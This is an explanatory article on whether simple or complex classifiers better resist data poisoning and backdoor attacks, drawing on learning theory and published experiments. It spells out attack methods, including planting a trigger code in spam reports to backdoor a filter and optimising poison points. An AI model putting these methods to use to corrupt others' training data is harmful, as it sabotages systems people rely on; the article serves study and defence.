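# How model complexity affects a classifier's resistance to data poisoning and backdoor attacks

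## Two aims of data poisoning, and what "complex" means for a classifier

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone tampers with a model's training examples to make the model misbehave. The usual targets are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs of road signs into types of sign. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

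Attackers who poison training data have two main aims. Availability poisoning makes a classifier err on ordinary inputs often enough that people stop using it. Backdoor poisoning leaves behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged but makes the classifier give a label the attacker chose whenever an input carries a certain mark, called the trigger. Whether a simple or a complex classifier resists poisoning better may differ between the two attacks. It also depends on what "complex" means, since researchers use at least half a dozen measures of complexity.

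### How training works and where an attacker gets in

Training starts from a set of inputs x₁ … xₙ (the words of an email, the pixels of a photograph), each with its correct class yᵢ. The classifier is a function f with adjustable numbers w, its parameters. A loss function scores how badly the output of f disagrees with the label, and the training algorithm looks for the w that makes this total small:

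Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ) + λ · Ω(w)

The second term is a form of regularisation, a penalty or limit that keeps the learned function simple. Ω(w) is often the sum of the squared parameters, and λ sets the penalty's weight. After training, the developer checks the classifier's accuracy on examples not used in training.

That sum includes every training example, whoever supplied it. An attacker who inserts a few hundred examples adds a few hundred terms, and the algorithm will reduce those terms along with the rest if f is flexible enough.

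*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, describes three situations that expose a developer to poisoning. The developer may train a model from scratch on data from outside sources. They may download a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller data set for a new task. Or they may outsource the training to a contractor, who then controls the training procedure as well as the data.

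Spam filters are an old example of exposure through outside data, since anyone can send mail and so contribute training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied SpamBayes, a filter that an organisation might retrain every week on the mail it receives. They let their attacker write the body of a message but not its headers, and assumed that attack mail is always labelled "spam" in the training set. Attackers can sometimes tamper with labels too. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described spammer groups that reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

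### The two aims, and one in between

A mail provider might retrain its spam filter each week on users' mail and spam reports. Someone who wants to ruin the filter can use a dictionary attack, sending messages stuffed with ordinary words. The filter trains on these messages as spam and gives each of those words a higher spam score, so legitimate mail that contains them starts to land in the spam folder. In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, who named the attack, 101 such messages, 1% of a training set of 10,000, did enough damage that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on.

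A spammer planting a backdoor wants the filter to keep working except on his own mail. He picks a mark that normal messages never contain, such as the code "QX-7719" in the last line, sends mail with that code to accounts he controls, and reports each message as "not spam". The filter learns to associate the code with legitimate mail and then passes any spam that contains it. The spammer has to plant the code in the training data and later include it in the mail he wants delivered, which is the test data. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both.

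Subpopulation poisoning lies between these aims. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes each attack by a target distribution, where the attacker wants errors, and a clean distribution, where accuracy must stay the same. In availability poisoning, the target is all natural inputs, and the attacker has no accuracy to preserve. In backdoor poisoning, the target is natural inputs with the trigger added, and accuracy must stay the same on all natural inputs without it. In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker wants errors on one subgroup of natural inputs, such as mail from a particular supplier, and no change on the rest. The misclassified inputs are unaltered, as in availability poisoning, but overall accuracy may barely change, as with a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the paper's attack needed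 only 126 poisoned examples to raise the error on one subgroup to 74% while accuracy elsewhere stayed close to normal.

### Poison fraction, clean accuracy and attack success rate

The poison fraction is the share of the training set that the attacker controls, but papers calculate it differently. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) divides the number of added points by the size of the clean set, so 1,000 points added to 10,000 count as 10%, although they make up 9.1% of the data the model trains on. The difference is negligible at 1%, but a nominal 100% means that only half of the training data is poisoned. Counting examples can also understate the attacker's contribution. In one version of the dictionary attack, 204 messages made up 2% of the mail but contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the entire original data set.

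Clean accuracy is accuracy on untampered test inputs. Attack success rate measures how often a backdoor works. The tester adds the trigger to test inputs from every class except the one the attacker wants the model to output, then calculates the share that the model assigns to that class. The made-up results below are for the mail provider, with a test set of 500 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages. For the last two columns, the tester adds the spammer's code to the same 500 spam messages.

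| Training data | Legitimate mail passed | Spam caught | Clean accuracy | Spam with the code passed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 490 | 480 | 97.0% | 20 | 4% |
| Availability poisoning | 300 | 470 | 77.0% | 30 | 6% |
| Backdoor poisoning | 489 | 479 | 96.8% | 490 | 98% |

Availability poisoning lowers clean accuracy by twenty points, which any routine check would catch. The backdoor lowers it by 0.2 points, or two messages in a thousand. Chance alone moves the accuracy on a test of this size by about half a point, so the developer has no reason to suspect anything. Only someone who knows the code can run the test behind the last two columns. The unpoisoned filter has a 4% attack success rate because it lets some spam through anyway, and an attack success rate means little until one subtracts such ordinary errors. A subpopulation attack would also be hard to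 spot in clean accuracy. If the supplier sends ten of the thousand test messages, misclassifying all ten lowers accuracy by only one point.

The standard backdoor in image experiments comes from *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They used MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and a neural network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. They copied a random share of the training images and added a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, where the originals are always dark. They then gave the copies a false label and retrained the network. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of relabelling one digit as another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the marked images.

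Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on American road signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Their networks classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three stickers, compared with 90.0% for the network trained without poisoned data. With one sticker, however, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

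Their attacker was a dishonest contractor who could also alter the training settings, and in some cases had to. Many later experiments use the patch but no longer assume that the attacker controls training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, for example, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of some training images, relabel those images as class 0, and train in the ordinary way.

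### Three forms of availability attack

Two experiments on availability poisoning can differ so much in method that their results say little about each other.

The crudest method is random label flipping, in which the attacker gives randomly chosen training examples wrong labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. These errors push in no consistent direction, and NIST notes that the attacker may need a large share of the data. A cleverer attacker chooses which labels to flip. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known, so these attackers rely on rules of thumb.

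Other attackers compute a small number of harmful points and add them to the clean data. Biggio and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, did this early on, for an attacker who knows both the learning algorithm and the training data. The task has two levels. For a clean training set D, a set of poison points P and separate validation data V, the attacker wants to

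choose P to maximise loss(V; w\*), where w\* minimises loss(D ∪ P; w).

The attacker has to predict how each candidate P would change the trained model. For a support vector machine, whose training problem is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single optimum), the attacker can calculate exactly how w\* shifts when a poison point moves. Deep networks are not convex, so the calculation is slow and approximate. Lu and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier attacks on deep networks to this difficulty, because the methods either assumed convexity or required too much computation. They train a second network to produce tens of thousands of poison points at once. The difficulty also complicates comparisons by complexity, since an attack may fail against a large model either because the model resists it or because the attacker optimised badly.

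A third group of attacks changes every training example slightly and keeps all the labels. The altered examples are called "unlearnable examples", and people often make them to protect data, such as photographs they want to publish without letting others train on them. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists "availability attacks" among the other names for this method, so a paper with that phrase in its title may be about this method alone. The 2026 paper also discusses an earlier finding that many of these perturbations act as shortcuts. The patterns are too faint for people to see, but a simple linear model can match them to the labels, and a network that relies on them learns little about the pictures themselves.

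Unlearnable examples depend on covering nearly all of the training data. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) mixed them with clean images and found that accuracy was generally slightly higher than with clean training. The paper's own attack lowered accuracy only slightly when 10, 20 or 30% of the images were perturbed. Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker who adds points to someone else's data can never reach full coverage. A mail provider can therefore learn rather little about its spam filter from an experiment on unlearnable examples.

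### The main families of classifier

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its decision boundary, the surface that separates the classes, is flat. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine are linear models with different loss functions.

A kernel machine compares a new input with stored training examples and gives the most weight to the most similar ones, so its decision boundary can be curved. A common similarity measure is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

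A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single feature, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A random forest trains many trees, with some randomness in each, and averages their outputs. Boosting trains trees one after another, fitting each to the errors the earlier ones left.

A neural network passes the input through layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The last layer is in effect a linear model applied to the representation that the earlier layers have built. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images before transformers, apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they are good at detecting a pattern wherever it appears.

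### What counts as complexity

A model's complexity here means its capacity, the range of functions it can fit. Model families control capacity through different settings, of which regularisation strength is the most widely available. A larger λ in the training objective gives a simpler function. In kernel machines, the width of the kernel also matters. When γ is large, the kernel is narrow, so each training example influences only its close neighbours and the boundary can bend around a single point. In a decision tree, capacity grows with depth. Three levels of questions give at most eight leaves, while a tree at full depth can give nearly every training example its own leaf.

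Many researchers measure a neural network's complexity by its number of parameters. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) use this measure in *Fragile Giants* to study whether larger models are more open to subpopulation poisoning. Training time also affects complexity, because a network that passes over the data more often fits unusual examples more closely. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) vary both size and training time for networks, comparing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 and 10 passes with 50. For linear models and kernel machines, they vary λ and γ.

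Theorists often prefer the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A straight line can split three points in a plane in all eight ways if they do not lie in a row, but no set of four points can be split in all sixteen, so lines in a plane have VC dimension 3. Linear models with d features have VC dimension d + 1. The VC dimension describes what the class could fit. It does not account for how long the training algorithm runs or which of many equally good solutions it tends to reach.

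These measures can disagree. Nobody can say in general whether a ResNet-50 after 10 passes is more complex than a ResNet-18 after 50. Parameter counts are a particular problem. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examines some well-known plots of test error against the number of parameters. In one plot, the count rose at first because a single tree gained leaves, and once the tree could grow no further, it rose because more trees were averaged together. Adding leaves could eventually increase the error, but adding trees never did. A hundred averaged trees have about a hundred times the parameters of one, but they are no more complex in the sense that matters for overfitting. Similarly, when linear regression has more features than training examples, the usual solution, which keeps the weights as small as possible, uses only as many dimensions as there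 are examples, however many parameters the developer adds.

### Comparisons within a family and between families

If an experimenter trains the same kernel machine on the same poisoned data with ten values of λ, only λ can explain the differences in attack success rate. *Backdoor Learning Curves* makes comparisons of this kind, and they can support a claim about capacity. The experimenter still has to check clean accuracy, because a filter penalized heavily enough to ignore the spammer's code may also have stopped telling spam from legitimate mail.

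A linear model and a random forest differ in many ways at once. The forest has a stepped boundary rather than a flat one, averages over many trees, and chooses features by a different rule. Developers often prepare the data differently as well. Khan and Abusaqer found that random label flips hurt two linear models far more than a random forest, while a patch backdoor succeeded against all three. They rescaled the pixel values for the linear models as part of training. If the forest does better against label flips, its capacity or its averaging may be the reason, and such a comparison cannot separate their effects. An experimenter could test the averaging by varying the number of trees at a fixed depth, and test capacity by varying the depth with a fixed number of trees.

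## Theory of availability poisoning: how bad data moves rigid and flexible decision boundaries

A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, and every training example helps set its position, so one mislabelled example can change the answers for inputs far away from it. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so a bad example changes answers only in its own neighbourhood. Availability poisoning has to cause errors on many ordinary inputs, so this local effect may make the more flexible nearest-neighbour classifier harder to poison, depending on where the attacker puts the bad data.

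### A worked example on a line

In a simple example, two classes of numbers have 100 training points each. The negative class has mean −1 and the positive class +1, and both follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5. A nearest-mean classifier averages the training points of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closer average. Its threshold lies halfway between the averages, at 0. That is two standard deviations from either mean, so 2.3% of inputs fall on the wrong side. A nearest-neighbour classifier errs on about 3.4%, because it copies the label of the closest training point, which may belong to the wrong class where the two classes overlap.

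An attacker now adds ten points at x = 10 and labels them negative. The average of the negative class becomes

(100 × (−1) + 10 × 10) / 110 = 0,

and the threshold moves to 0.5. This is only one standard deviation from the positive mean, so 15.9% of positive inputs fall on the wrong side, against 0.1% of negative ones. The average error rises to 8.0%. The nearest-neighbour classifier hardly changes, because the ten points decide only inputs above about 6, and neither class has any there.

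Suppose the attacker instead flips 5% of the labels at random in each class, which again makes ten bad examples. The two averages shrink to about −0.9 and +0.9, but their midpoint stays at 0, apart from random variation, so the nearest-mean error stays at 2.3%. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, one input in twenty now has a nearest neighbour with a false label, and the error rises by about five points.

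The attacker can also hurt the nearest-neighbour classifier by scattering added points through the positive class instead of putting them far away. The nearest-neighbour figures below are averages for large samples.

| Attack with ten bad examples | Nearest-mean error | Nearest-neighbour error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Add negative labels at x = 10 | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| Flip five labels in each class | 2.3% | 8.1% |
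| Add negative labels throughout the positive class | 2.5% | 7.7% |

A less flexible version of the nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote among the 15 closest points. Random flips have almost no effect well inside either class, because the chance that at least eight of 15 labels are false is about two in ten million. Coordinated points are harder to outvote. If the attacker places all ten negatively labelled points at x = 1, those points still win the vote for roughly 7% of positive inputs.

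For the nearest-mean classifier, the distance of the bad points matters as much as their number. If the system rejects inputs outside the range −3 to 3, ten bad points at the edge move the threshold only to 0.18, and the error is 3.0%. If the system accepts them at x = 100, the negative average rises above the positive one, and the classifier labels every ordinary input positive.

### The attacker's two-level problem

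On a line, a good attack is easy to see. With thousands of features the attacker has to search for one, which means solving the two-level problem from the previous section, with clean data D, poison points P and validation data V. The full version adds the victim's regularisation and two restrictions on the attacker: C is the set of points the system accepts, and ε is his budget relative to the size of D. He has to

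choose P to maximise R(w\*) = loss(V; w\*),

subject to P ⊆ C and |P| ≤ ε|D|,

where w\* minimises T(w) = loss(D ∪ P; w) + λ · Ω(w).

The outer level is the attacker's choice and the inner level is the victim's training run. To improve a poison point x step by step, the attacker needs to know how R changes when x moves, but x affects R only through the trained parameters. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, set out the standard way round this. At the end of training, the slope of T with respect to w is zero. When x moves, the slope is no longer zero, and w\* has to shift until it is zero again. Working out that shift gives

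dR/dx = −(∂²T/∂x∂w) · (∂²T/∂w²)⁻¹ · (∂R/∂w).

The left factor measures how much moving x changes the slope. The middle factor divides by the curvature of T, since parameters shift less when the curvature is higher. The right factor converts that shift into a change in validation loss.

For a regularised convex model, the attacker can compute every term. With 1,000 features, the curvature is a matrix of a million numbers. For a network with ten million parameters, the matrix has a hundred trillion entries, and it may have no inverse because T can be flat in some directions. Training a network can also end at many different points, and a small change in the poison or a different random start can lead to one that the formula does not describe.

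Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) note in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that the outer problem is too hard to solve exactly even for convex models, but they found two shortcuts. First, they proved that an attacker of a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression can do as much damage with all the poison at two distinct points as with it spread over more, so the attacker has only two positions to optimise. Second, the attacker can choose "decoy" parameters that do badly on test data but fit the training data well, then look for poison points that make training produce those parameters. Neither shortcut applies directly to deep networks.

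The formula appears to favour simple models, because a larger λ adds to the curvature and the same bad point then moves the parameters less. Demontis and colleagues argue similarly that strong regularisation protects against availability poisoning, though they warn against comparing complexity across different learning algorithms. Koh and colleagues describe an opposing effect. A heavily regularised model is less able to fit a few poisoned points alongside the clean ones, so it has to compromise between them, and raising the penalty can make it more vulnerable. The formula can't be used to tell which effect is larger, because it describes a small movement of one point, while a real attack adds many points far from the clean data. Answering that question requires measurements on small classifiers.

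### What protects a linear model

Attacks that ruin a linear classifier on one data set may barely affect it on another. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, asked whether this is because some data are inherently hard to poison or because the attacks are not good enough. They solved the two-level problem exactly for two classes of equal size and spread, each following a bell curve on a line. The victim minimises the hinge loss used in support vector machines, which grows in proportion to how far a point lies on the wrong side. The slope of the classifier is fixed at +1 or −1, so training chooses only the threshold and which side of it counts as positive. The attacker may place points anywhere between −u and u.

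They proved that the attacker never needs more than two kinds of poison, points at u with a negative label and points at −u with a positive label. The attack has one of two outcomes. Let δ be the distance between the class means, σ the standard deviation, and Φ(z) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the attack shifts the threshold by s, the error becomes

½ Φ((−δ + 2s) / 2σ) + ½ Φ((−δ − 2s) / 2σ).

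If the poison is extreme enough, it reverses the classifier, so that it labels the positive side negative and the error becomes Φ(δ / 2σ).

In the worked example, the damage from poisoning depends heavily on the loss function. Ten poison points, equal to 5% of the 200 clean ones, can shift the hinge-loss threshold by at most s = 0.06, which raises the error from 2.3% to 2.4%. The same ten points at x = 10 moved the nearest-mean threshold by 0.5 and raised the error to 8.0%. Both classifiers draw one threshold on a line, so they have the same capacity. But a distant point changes an average in proportion to its distance, while its effect on the hinge-loss threshold is the same at 10 as at 3. This protection ends at about u = 35. Beyond that, misclassifying the ten poison points adds more loss than misclassifying the clean data, so the classifier reverses its predictions and the error rises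 to 97.7%. A real support vector machine can also change its slope, which lets the effect of a distant point grow with distance, so the fixed slope makes the model look more robust than it would be in use.

Wide separation between the classes helps the defender whether poisoning shifts the threshold or reverses the classifier. Fewer inputs lie near the threshold, so a shift misclassifies fewer of them, and a reversal adds more loss on the clean data. Restricting poison points to a small range also helps, because it limits the loss that each one can add.

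For data with many features, Suya and colleagues proved only an upper limit. Let w be the weights of the classifier trained on clean data, and let the size of C be the difference between the largest and smallest value of w·x that the attacker may use. The error after the best possible attack is at most

clean loss + ε · ℓ(size of C),

where ℓ is the loss of a point that far on the wrong side. The limit can be very loose. In the worked example with inputs between −3 and 3, it comes to 0.20 + 0.05 × (1 + 6) = 55%, and the true worst case is 2.4%. Its use is in showing which quantities to measure. The authors therefore measured the separation of the classes along w, and divided it once by their spread and once by the size of C. They then compared both ratios with the damage from the best of four known attacks on a linear support vector machine, at a budget of 3%.

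| Data set | Error before attack | Added error, in points | Separation / spread | Separation / size of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
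| Enron (spam and legitimate email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without the 3% of points near the boundary | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The ratios identify the very fragile email data and the sturdy digits. The error before the attack would not have done so, because the filtered Enron data have the lowest error of all and suffer the most damage. The ratios are less reliable in the middle of the table, where Dogfish has better separation relative to spread than digits 4 and 9 but suffers more damage. The result is a correlation across only seven data sets, as the paper acknowledges, and the ratios do not predict the size of the damage. Filtering outliers from the Enron data raised separation relative to the size of C from 0.01 to 0.11, close to the figure for digits 4 and 9. The attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, probably because the two classes overlapped as much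 as before.

In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using representations from networks trained on clean photographs. Deeper networks and longer training separated the classes better, and poisoning then did less damage; the correlation between added error and each ratio was −0.98. The experiment supports putting a simple classifier on top of a good, clean representation. It does not show that a network resists poison in its own training data, because these networks were trained only on clean data.

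An earlier result limits the damage on a particular data set directly. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, considered a defender who removes outliers and then minimises a convex loss. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so that total cannot exceed

U(w) = clean loss(w) + ε · (largest loss at w of any point that passes the filter)

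for any w one cares to try. The lowest U that the defender can find is an approximate limit on the damage from every attack, including ones nobody has invented. For a defender who knows the true centre of each class, they calculated that 30% added poison could not push the error above 7% on digits 1 and 7, or above 10% on Dogfish. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, 3% was enough to raise the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the large number of irrelevant features in the reviews, which give the attacker more room to hide from the filter. Each extra feature also adds to a linear model's capacity, so in this case capacity and exposure grow together. The filter itself can fail too. When the defender had to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error on digits 1 and 7 to 40%.

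### Limits that apply to every learner

Some results hold for any model the defender uses. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee an error below e only if the attacker controls less than e/(1 + e) of the training data. For an error of 10%, the limit is 9.1%.

The proof takes two candidate rules that disagree about two rare inputs, A and B. One rule labels A positive and B negative, and the other does the reverse. Under either rule, the rare positive input makes up a share e of the positive examples, and the rare negative input makes up a share e of the negative ones. An attacker who controls a share β of the data adds copies of A and B with the wrong labels. Once β = (1 − β)e, or equivalently β = e/(1 + e), each label appears equally often on each of the two inputs. The data then look the same under both rules, and the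 learner can only guess which is correct. The argument does not depend on capacity and works for almost any set of rules. Random label flips are much less harmful, and for some sets of rules a suitable learner can still learn at any flip rate below 50%.

Kearns and Li also give a result that favours the defender. Given enough data, a learner that chooses the rule with the fewest training mistakes reaches error e as long as the attacker controls less than a fraction e/4 of the training data. Distance mattered so much in the worked example because the learner did not simply count mistakes. Ten negative labels at x = 10 add ten mistakes to any sensible threshold, so they don't change which of these thresholds makes the fewest. Practical learners minimise a smooth loss instead of counting mistakes, because finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is usually too slow.

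How much data is enough depends on the model's capacity. Let d be the model's VC dimension, and let Δ be the gap between the tolerable limit e/(1 + e) and the share of the data that the attacker controls. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner needs at least on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples. A more complex model therefore needs more data to withstand the same share of poison, and the amount needed grows as the attacker's share approaches the limit.

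Capacity matters more when attackers know which input they want the model to misclassify. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees that input before replacing a share η of the training set. If some rule in the model class makes no errors on clean data, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is proportional to d · η, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

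*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) explains the role of capacity by comparing inputs to coins. A class with VC dimension d can label d inputs independently, so each input is like a coin whose bias the learner has to estimate from about 1/d of the data. An attacker who can corrupt a share η of the data and knows which coin the test will use can corrupt only that coin's tosses, and so controls a share d · η of them. With ten coins and 1% of the data, the attacker controls 10% of that coin's tosses. An attacker who wants errors everywhere gains nothing from this, because corrupting a tenth of the data for one coin in ten affects about 1% of predictions overall. Greater capacity therefore increases the damage to a chosen input, but it need not increase average damage if the learner has enough data.

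Chornomaz and colleagues show that when no rule in the class is perfect, the unavoidable extra error on a targeted input grows roughly as √(d · η). The learner has to make random choices to achieve this rate, since an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best rule, as Hanneke and colleagues had shown.

### Why these results say little about trained networks

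The bounds are uninformative for modern networks, which can have millions of parameters and a VC dimension in the millions. If d is one million and the attacker replaces a single image out of 50,000, then d · η is 20, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. The lower bound does show that such an attack would be devastating for some data distribution, but photographs need not be distributed that way. In the coin example, each input has to be learned separately, whereas a network that has learned to recognise one truck will usually recognise others.

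The theorem of Chornomaz and colleagues shows how the error grows with capacity, but its constants leave the bounds too far apart to help a developer choose between two models, even small ones. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the unavoidable extra error is at least 0.3%, and the upper limit is above 100%. That upper limit was also proved for a learner that picks rules at random, favouring those with few mistakes, whereas networks learn by gradient descent.

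The limit of Steinhardt and colleagues fails for a different reason. It uses loss on clean training data to approximate test loss, which is reasonable for a well-regularised linear model. But a network that memorises its training set can bring its training loss close to zero with or without poison, and its test error may still be high. The nearest-neighbour classifier trained on flipped labels likewise makes no errors on its training set but misclassifies 8.1% of new inputs.

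Theorists have proved a few guarantees for networks of realistic size, under narrow conditions. *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack* (Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar, 2020) proves that training still comes close to the true weights when an attacker alters any or all of the training labels, each by no more than a fixed amount. How close it comes depends on that amount. The network has two layers and one shared set of weights, and it predicts a number instead of a class. The theorem holds only if the true labels come from a network of the same form, the inputs are symmetric around zero, and training uses a special rule in place of gradient descent. The attacker cannot add inputs, so the theorem does not cover even the ten points at x = 10.

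## Theory of backdoors: spare capacity and the strength of trigger an attacker needs

A backdoor attacker needs a classifier that can follow two rules at once, the ordinary rule on clean inputs and the attacker's rule on triggered ones. Unlike availability poisoning, this does not require pushing the decision boundary through clean data. The classifier's ability to follow both rules depends on how much of its capacity the clean data leave free. Whether it learns the attacker's rule in training also depends on the number of poisoned examples and the strength of their trigger.

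### A backdoor in a linear classifier

Suppose a spam filter describes each message by three numbers. In clean mail, x₁ lies between 1 and 3 for spam and between −3 and −1 for legitimate messages. The second number, x₂, varies but has nothing to do with the class. The third, x₃, is 1 if the message contains the spammer's code and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 in all clean mail. A linear classifier computes

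w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

and treats the message as spam if the result is positive. The weights (1, 0, 0) classify all clean mail correctly.

The attacker now adds spam messages with x₃ = 1 and the label "legitimate". The weights (1, 0, −4) fit both the clean examples and the new ones. On clean mail the score is still x₁, because w₃ multiplies zero. On spam with the code the score is x₁ − 4, which lies between −3 and −1, and legitimate mail with the code scores even lower. Because these scores are all negative, the filter classifies every message with the code as legitimate, while its accuracy on clean mail stays at 100%.

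The boundary is still flat, but it has tilted along x₃. The clean data don't vary in that direction, so they don't constrain the tilt. Being linear therefore doesn't make a model safe from backdoors. The same problem arises with MNIST digits. Their bottom right corner is always dark, so a linear model can put any weight on a pixel there without changing its predictions on clean images.

### Memorization capacity

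Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this observation into a general condition. They consider binary classification with a model class, the set of functions the learner may choose from. One function in the set, h\*, labels every input correctly. The attacker knows h\* and the distribution of clean data, and picks a trigger from a permitted set. A permitted trigger must not change an input's true label, just as a sticker on a stop sign doesn't change what the sign is. The attacker draws m clean inputs from the class he wants the model to misclassify, adds the trigger, gives them the target label and puts them in the training set.

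The learner then picks any function that makes no errors on the combined training set. The attack succeeds if such a function exists and the one the learner picks gives the target label to nearly all new triggered inputs, however many clean examples the learner has. With enough clean examples, this function also makes few errors on clean inputs.

Memorization capacity measures how much spare capacity a model class has for backdoors. It is the largest number k of separate, non-empty regions of the input space that the class can memorize. The class can memorize k regions if, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to label them, it contains a function that gives every region its assigned label and still agrees with h\* on clean data with probability 1. The regions have to lie where clean data practically never fall, since otherwise some labellings would contradict h\*.

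Only regions that a permitted trigger can reach matter for a backdoor. Such a region consists of the triggered versions of all inputs outside the target class. Manoj and Blum prove that some permitted trigger gives a successful backdoor if the capacity for such regions is at least 1, and that none does if it is zero.

The first half of the proof uses standard learning theory. When the capacity is at least 1, some function fits the clean and the poisoned examples without error. Given enough examples of each kind, any function that fits them all will also do well on new inputs of each kind. The second half assumes that an attack works to any desired precision. Clean inputs must then almost never fall in the triggered region, because otherwise the backdoor would cause errors on clean inputs. The model class also contains h\*, which labels the region correctly, and another function that gives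 it the attacker's label. The class can therefore memorize the region, so the capacity is not zero.

A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. The number of poisoned examples that suffices for one is on the order of

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs that may escape and δ is the chance that the attack fails. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula. As the clean data grow, the attacker's share of the training set can shrink towards zero while the attack keeps working.

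The formula grows with the VC dimension, but the number of poisoned messages it gives is sufficient and may be more than the minimum. In the three-number example, if the filter ignores x₂, a single poisoned message with x₁ = 3 is enough, because any weights that fit that message also let through every coded spam message with a smaller x₁.

### How much room different problems leave

Memorization capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension, but it may be far lower. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the clean data and the permitted triggers as well as the model class, so the same linear model can be highly vulnerable to backdoors on one data set and immune on another.

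If the clean data occupy only s of d dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s, because the clean data don't constrain its weights in the unused directions, just as they don't constrain w₃ in the spam filter. With 10,000 features and data that vary in only 2,000 directions, an attacker could plant at least 8,000 backdoors at once. The attacker may not even need to know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works with high probability once d is at least on the order of s · log(s/δ) / γ², where γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean input. A random direction in that many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the few that the data use.

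A linear classifier has a capacity of zero when the clean data fill a convex region, one without holes or dents, up to the boundary between the classes. Any half-space that contains two points also contains everything between them, so a second linear classifier that agrees with h\* on almost all clean data must agree with it everywhere inside the region. A similar argument about straight lines shows that the two cannot disagree on the region's outer edge either. In the spam filter, the weights (1, 0, −4) were harmless only because clean mail never varied in x₃. If it had varied, a clean spam message with x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0.5 would have scored −1 and passed the filter.

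In the remaining example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true rule changes its label s times, and the learner may use any rule with up to d changes. The capacity is then at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because giving one point inside an interval the opposite label takes two changes, one to switch at that point and one to switch back. If the true rule needs 2 changes and the learner allows 10, the capacity is at least four. Every two further changes the learner allows make room for another such point, which is the most direct case in the theory of complexity creating exposure. The example is artificial, though, because a trigger would have to move every input of a class onto a few single points.

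Under the theorems, a capacity of zero rules out perfect backdoors, but useful ones can still exist. Suppose one clean message in a million happens to contain the spammer's code. Some clean data then fall in the triggered region, so the model class can no longer memorize that region in the strict sense. Yet a filter with the backdoor would make only one extra mistake per million clean messages, which a spammer would accept.

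### What a limit on the weights does

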